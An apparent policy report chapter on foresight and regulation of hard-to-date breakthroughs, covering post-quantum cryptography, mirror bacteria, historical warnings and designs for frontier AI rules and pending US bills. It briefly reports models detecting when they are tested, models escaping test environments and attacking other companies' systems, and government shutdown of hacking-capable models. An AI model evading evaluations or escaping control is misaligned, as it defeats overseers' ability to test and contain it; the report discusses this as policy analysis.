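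Gracia proposes counting a topic as a success if its number of papers per year triples within three years and reaches at least 100, and as a failure if the number falls by 30 percent or more. Of all the biomedical topics Gracia tracked, 1.4 percent succeeded and 9.4 percent failed. But Gracia's software filters candidates before choosing among them, and about 22 percent of the filtered candidates succeeded.

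The choice between these base rates can determine whether the JRC's experts seem to have done better than chance. Suppose that 20 of the JRC's 93 signals had succeeded by this rule. Drawing 93 topics at random from all of biomedicine would produce about one success on average, so 20 would be an excellent result. But drawing them from a pool like Gracia's candidates would produce about 21, so the experts would have added nothing.

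Gracia's software picked successes 71 percent of the time in a test on past years, but Gracia already knew the outcomes when developing it and has not published how it works. A fairer test will come in 2029 and 2030, when Gracia plans to open lists already sealed with a cryptographic fingerprint, which proves that nobody has altered them since. Any foresight unit could seal its lists this way at almost no cost. The score would still measure only growth in the number of papers, so it would count a fashionable topic with no practical use as a success and miss a dangerous technology that only three laboratories understood.

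### Replacing encryption before it breaks

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption used across the early internet, although no such computer existed. RSA, one such encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a very large number. Shor turned this problem into a search for a repeating pattern.

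To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order, so the pattern has a length of 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, which lies between 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the factors are 3 and 5. The numbers used in practice have more than 600 digits, and the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length efficiently. A related method breaks the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

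For two decades governments did little about this in public. In 2015 the US National Security Agency announced plans to move to quantum-resistant methods, and the following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. NIST accepted 69 proposals into the first round and published them, and cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's designs.

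NIST was right to give researchers time to attack the candidate methods. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two others broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. A government that had adopted either method early would have given up encryption that no existing machine could break for something a laptop could break. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024 and chose a backup method, based on different mathematics, in March 2025.

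Nobody had to know when a quantum computer would arrive to see that the work was urgent. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the reasoning as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the switch to new encryption will take, and z is the time until a capable quantum computer exists. If the inequality holds, some secrets will leak, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. For example, if medical records must stay private for 20 years and the health service needs 10 years to change its systems, the records are at risk from any capable quantum computer that arrives within 30 years. A government can estimate x and y fairly well, and it needs only a rough idea of z.

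Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption have fallen steeply. Quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a typical RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered this to 20 million in 2019, running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered it to under a million, running for less than a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with fewer than 100,000. These reductions came from better algorithms and error correction, so anyone who watched only the hardware would have missed them. The newest designs rely on connections between qubits that engineers have yet to demonstrate at scale.

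As a result, the deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption have begun to look less safe. A NIST draft from November 2024 would discourage the most common RSA keys after 2030 and forbid RSA altogether after 2035. It would also forbid elliptic-curve methods after 2035, which are widely used and which a quantum computer could also break. Britain and the European Union also aim to complete most of the switch by 2035, with the most sensitive systems several years earlier. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve signatures behind Bitcoin in minutes, and the company set a target of 2029 for its own switch.

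By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used quantum-resistant key exchange, mostly because a few browser makers and network companies had turned it on for everybody. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are further behind, as are machines that are hard to update, such as industrial controllers and satellites. If governments meet their 2035 target, the response will have taken 41 years from Shor's discovery.

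### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Chemists already make small mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

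In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Their argument needed knowledge from several weakly connected fields. Synthetic biologists knew how someone might build such a cell. Immunologists knew that many of the body's defences recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might not notice mirror-image ones. Ecologists said that viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria would probably be unable to attack it, and plant scientists saw similar gaps in the defences of crops. Each group had known its own part for years, but together the parts suggested that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove it from the environment. This resembles Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge, except that the conclusion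 was a danger instead of a treatment.

The warning was also unusual because some of the scientists who issued it had been working towards mirror cells themselves. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, gave up the goal after studying the risks.

They judged that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and identified what was missing. Nobody had made a working mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, although in 2022 a Chinese team led by Ting Zhu had made a mirror enzyme that could produce its RNA parts. Nor had anyone built a living cell, mirror or ordinary, from non-living components.

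The danger is a prediction, because testing it fully would mean making the organism. A mirror bacterium might grow poorly, since it could not digest most of the sugars and proteins around it. The scientists replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and that ordinary bacteria can live on them. Zhu has argued that mirror life is a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Almost nobody defends building the bacterium. The disagreement is mostly about where research should stop, because a mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

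Institutions responded quickly by the standards of science policy. In February 2025, 50 years after the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, scientists meeting in California signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research shows it to be safe. Further conferences followed in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. None of this legally binds laboratories, so for now restraint depends on funders and the few people with the skills to create mirror life.

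### Why these warnings led to action

In both cases, experts could explain step by step how the harm would happen. They could also name what was still missing, a large enough quantum computer or a mirror ribosome, so others could track progress towards it. There were also specific steps to take, as cryptographers could replace the vulnerable mathematics and biologists could choose not to make the mirror organism.

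A JRC list provides none of these things. It can show officials that a topic is growing, but someone still has to work out what harm it could do and who could prevent it. Neither warning seems to have come from a general scan of the literature. Such a scan would probably have missed both, because Shor's result was a single paper in 1994 and mirror bacteria were a goal for only a handful of laboratories.

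It also helped that few powerful people stood to lose. No industry depended on mirror bacteria. Switching to new encryption is expensive (in 2024 the White House estimated that it would cost about $7.1 billion for US government systems over ten years), but most users keep the same services. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI have a much harder task, because the systems that worry them are also the ones companies most want to build.

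These two cases were chosen because people acted on the warnings, so they can't show how often a good warning leads to action. It is also too early to tell whether the action was worthwhile, because no quantum computer has broken a cryptographic key in real use and no mirror bacterium exists.

### A sound warning and a false alarm

One OTA report met all three conditions but changed little. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. The following year OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. He explained which technologies were missing and how the Soviet Union could defeat the shield, and Congress could have acted by refusing to fund the program.

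Instead, critics used the paper to argue against OTA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the project, and experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended it. Congress gave the project less than Reagan asked for, but the United States still spent about $30 billion on it by 1993 without deploying a shield. Supporters of the project argue that even an imperfect defence put pressure on the Soviet Union, which is a different goal from the one Carter had assessed.

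The swine flu programme of 1976 went wrong in the opposite way. That February a soldier at Fort Dix, in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had infected about 200 others. Experts knew how such a virus could kill, and they had a vaccine. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and about 45 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the programme in December because the vaccine had caused a form of paralysis in roughly one in every 100,000 people who received it.

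Preparing was reasonable, given the harm another pandemic like that of 1918 could have done. But Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. The government could have made the doses in the spring, stored them, and started injections only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Waiting would have delayed protection somewhat if a pandemic had come, since vaccinating a country and developing immunity take weeks.

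The move to new encryption has a better safeguard against such a mistake. Many browsers now combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. If quantum computers never arrive, users will have lost a little speed. If the new method is broken as easily as SIKE was, the old one will still protect users against ordinary computers.

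## How can AI rules allow for breakthroughs that cannot be dated?

Governments could start replacing encryption without knowing when a powerful quantum computer would exist, because cryptographers had described both the harm and the remedy. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI often have no description of either. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem, which policy researchers now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

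One of Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. American companies began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Carmakers then designed more powerful engines that needed such fuel, and refineries invested in producing it. When governments turned against lead in the 1970s, they had to change the cars and the refineries together. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

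### Can better foresight remove the dilemma?

Leaded gasoline also shows why foresight may not be enough. Doctors warned American officials about it at a conference in 1925, only two years after sales began. The evidence was uncertain, the product was valuable, and the government let sales resume.

A simple calculation separates what foresight can improve from what it can't. Let p be the probability that a technology turns out to be harmful, and f the chance that an early rule fits the form the harm takes. Let D be the damage that a well-fitted early rule would avoid, compared with acting later, and C the cost of the rule. On average, acting early pays if:

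p × f × D > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that an early rule costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage. If the rule is certain to fit the technology, it is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 5 percent. If there is only an even chance that it fits, the probability of harm must be above 10 percent. If the rule is certain to fit, but would save only $4 billion because the government could correct the technology cheaply later, the probability must be above 25 percent.

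Foresight gives better estimates of p and can raise f, which eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI's progress, and nobody can learn from the research literature how millions of people will use a product. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, which lowers D and helps even when forecasts are poor.

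With AI, the period in which change is easy may be short. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that an AI system becomes infrastructure once other organisations arrange their work around it and cannot easily replace it. That usually takes years, but within a day of letting anyone download a model, as DeepSeek did with R1, a company loses the ability to recall it.

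Governments may also respond slowly even when they are watching AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Players acting as governments tended to react to events and make policy slowly, and were usually still dealing with the previous generation of AI. These findings are weak evidence about real governments, because they come from the three people who ran the sessions and the game was built around an AI race. But the paper's advice to write proposals that work across many possible futures follows from the dilemma even without this evidence.

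Lawmakers have four main designs to choose from, and each requires a different prediction.

| Design | What lawmakers have to predict | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | How much computing a dangerous model needs | A cheaper method |
| Capability trigger | Which abilities will be dangerous, and how to test for them | An ability nobody tests for |
| Approval before release or training | What officials will need to examine, and when | A hidden danger, or use before approval |
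| General preparedness | Which kinds of harm to expect, whatever causes them | Harm too fast or too large to contain |

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. The advantage of using compute is that a company knows the figure before training ends, and usually before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

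A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk unless the developer convinces the European Commission that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its benchmark results or number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

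California's threshold is harder to change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Both laws therefore provide a way to correct a wrong threshold, though Europe could do so much faster.

A fixed computing threshold will probably become too high, because better methods reduce the computing that a given capability needs. If they cut it to a third each year, a dangerous capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, after two years, which is far below California's threshold but still just above Europe's. After three years it would need 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both.

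The threefold yearly rate is an assumption, but it is close to several estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses roughly that rate for training methods, based on Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimates range from about 1.8 to 5.3. It adds an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as tool use and better prompting, gave a further factor of three a year. The saving that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain works out at a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment gives about 1.9 if its gains from data and models multiply.

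| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years | FLOP needed after three years | Time until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 9 times (with later improvements) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.0 years |

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest savings grew with the amount of compute, so developers with small budgets may catch up more slowly than the rates in the table suggest. A smooth rate also doesn't show sudden drops, which matter most here. If one new method cut the compute needed for a capability tenfold, that amount could fall from California's threshold to Europe's on the day somebody published the method.

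Legislators could lower the threshold automatically each year to match the expected improvement, but they would have to predict the rate. If they assumed a threefold yearly improvement and the true rate was twofold, the threshold after three years would be more than three times too low (27 / 8) and would cover many harmless models.

Compute thresholds are still defensible because the largest training runs keep growing, so the first model with a new capability will probably come from a company well above the threshold. Under the threefold assumption, regulators would then have about two years to study a capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP before anyone could reproduce it below 10²⁵. Compute is therefore a sensible basis for choosing which companies to examine first, but it is a poor test of whether a model is safe.

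### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes a duty on a developer when tests show that its model has a specified capability, however the model was produced. For example, a law could require a developer to secure a model against theft and restrict who can use it if tests show that the model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain that capability, or whether the cause will be more computing, better data or a new algorithm.

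AI companies have already tried this voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and deployment safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. A law would have to specify whether the duty starts when a test proves danger or, as in Anthropic's more cautious approach, when tests fail to rule it out.

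The choice matters because a test can easily miss a rare ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. If evaluators try 50 times, they have only a 39 percent chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). They need about 300 attempts to reach 95 percent. Once a million people have access to the model, somebody will see it succeed almost immediately. Users may also find better prompts or tools than the evaluators did, and some models can detect when they are in a test.

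The supply of evaluators also limits what testing rules can achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement works only if the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also questions whether to build a new industry of private assessors, because with only about five leading companies, the government might test models faster and more independently than private assessors would.

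A capability trigger can't cover an ability that nobody has thought of. In 2017 a legislator could have written a trigger for machine translation, the main task the transformer was tested on, but would have had little reason to write one for hacking. Regulators can reduce this weakness by requiring some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for surprising behaviour instead of working through a list. But a company is more likely to dispute the results of such a test, because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as failing.

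### Approval before release or training

An approval rule reverses the burden of proof. A company may not act until officials agree, so the rule blocks a new model by default, even one the legislature never foresaw. This is the strongest of the four designs for breakthroughs that cannot be dated, provided that officials can recognise a dangerous model when they examine one.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once called for licences for powerful models, before policy moved towards having companies publish their own safety frameworks. The US government has since moved partly back towards licensing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

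The timing of approval determines what it can prevent. If approval is required only before release, a company may already be using the model internally to build the next one. Approval before training comes early enough, but officials would have to judge a plan, and they can't reliably tell from a plan what the model will be able to do. A compromise is to approve training in stages and test the model at set points, so that officials have results to examine while the company can still stop.

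False alarms also do the most harm at the approval stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies submit 40 models a year and two are dangerous. If the tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others, officials will block an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones a year, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. A second test could clear most of the safe ones within weeks, and many people would accept that delay to stop a catastrophe. But some of those models would have helped hospitals find treatments or companies repair their software in the meantime, and those losses are much harder to see than an accident.

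Official procedures can add delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. A key meeting on its emergency approval took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. An AI regulator could publish such a notice in advance and tie the meeting date to when a company submits its model.

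### Preparing without knowing the source

The fourth design is to guard against the harm itself, whichever technology causes it. Hospitals that can run without their computers for a week are better prepared for a cyberattack by an AI agent, a criminal gang or a hostile government. Companies that make DNA to order can screen every order for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from an AI model. Such measures help with breakthroughs that nobody foresaw or that a company kept secret.

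General defences can prevent more harm than a stronger rule that covers fewer sources of harm. Suppose a regulation prevents 80 percent of the harm from the models it covers, but those models cause only half of all harm. The regulation then prevents 40 percent of the total. A general defence that prevents 40 percent of the harm from every source does equally well at first, and better once cheaper methods allow dangerous models to fall below the regulation's threshold.

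In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that superintelligence will follow. One reason is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that someone can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform their institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

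Their position depends partly on that forecast about pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues nearly the opposite, that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions change at their usual speed. If that is right, a government that waits for visible effects before reforming its institutions will act too late. But both sides recommend building institutions early and being ready to adapt, so a government can start on those preparations without deciding which forecast is right.

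Resilience has limits too. It works best against harms that come as many small incidents, such as fraud and ordinary hacking, because defenders can learn from each one. It would help much less against a lethal new pathogen or an AI system that its developers could no longer control. The work of building resilience is also spread across thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies, each of which gets only part of the benefit of its own spending.

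Preparedness can also include emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut their models down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors say in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by Lieu's office, that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If so, the government could act, but only by adapting a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. A kill switch would not work on copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

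Another bill would prepare for one particular breakthrough, AI that improves itself, without setting a date for it. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, CAISI would track to what extent AI systems research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides calls the bill a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Having such tools would not commit anyone to using them, but a government would need them if it decided to slow development.

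### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main approach | Who examines the models | Status on 4 December 2026 |
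|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Lori Trahan leads it, and no Republican has formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

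None of them is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control it, which may help, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with further tiers based on revenue and spending on AI. These tiers are a useful second filter because a company that spends billions on research remains covered even if more efficient methods bring its models below the compute threshold. They would miss a small company with a cheap and dangerous method. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan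 FRONTIER Act* welcomed the emphasis on large spenders because it leaves smaller innovators alone.

The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), also defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California, by the casualties or damage a single incident could cause. This definition helps companies know what to look for, but it would not cover a breakthrough that did its damage gradually, for example by making elections easier to manipulate.

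Supporters of independent verifiers say these bodies can update their tests faster than Congress can amend a law. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," said Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Freedman is probably right about the speed. But if companies choose and pay their verifiers, they may prefer lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. So the government would have to check the verifiers' work, which again requires expert staff.

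The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of an approval rule. Hashim and colleagues describe it as effectively formalising what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act goes further because it covers internal deployment, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a powerful model to itself. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability requires no forecast because a court looks at what happened. However, it deters only companies that can afford the damages, and no company could afford the damages from a true catastrophe.

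The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on speed would apply to any breakthrough, whatever its source and date. But growth in capabilities is hard to measure, because test scores are a poor guide to it. CAISI could limit computing instead, which is easier to measure, but better methods would weaken that limit just as they weaken a compute threshold.

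The bill's timetable is also a weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. By then, some forecasters expect AI to have replaced human AI researchers. At a threefold annual improvement, the computing needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth in those 18 months. Starting with the emergency powers is still right, because officials need time to hire evaluators and write standards.

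### Acting before certainty

The case for legislating now rests mostly on the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, which Congress left to regulate itself and is now much harder to change. Some AI harms would also be irreversible, and waiting for proof of such a harm means waiting until it has happened. The recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems have made the case easier to accept. None was a catastrophe, but they are evidence that developers do not fully control their models.

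Opponents of early rules can point to the European Union, where such rules were written for the wrong technology. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. ChatGPT, which has no single intended use, came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They could do this because the act had not yet passed. The compute threshold they added reflected how companies were building models in 2023, before reasoning models like R1 showed how much developers could gain from further training on checkable answers.

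Rules can become entrenched just as technologies do. Companies hire compliance staff, auditors build businesses around the required tests, and large firms may come to like costs that keep smaller rivals out. As a result, a rule can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. Legislatures also rarely want to reopen a major law they have just passed.

A badly written law could remove powers that the government already has. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked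 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Lawmakers can make mistakes in their rules easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended for technology. They can put thresholds in regulations that an agency can change, as the EU has done. They can let emergency orders expire unless officials renew them with new evidence, which limits the harm from a false alarm. They can also gather evidence before they settle on a permanent system. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would have started with a federal testing programme and given the government 360 days to recommend a permanent form of oversight based on the findings.

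Leaving room for state laws is another way to correct a federal mistake. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. If one state's approach fails, Congress can copy another's. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

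Companies reply that they can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules, and doing so is costly, especially for small firms. But none of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state could still raise a federal standard that was too low within its own borders, but only Congress or the new regulator could lower one that was too high.
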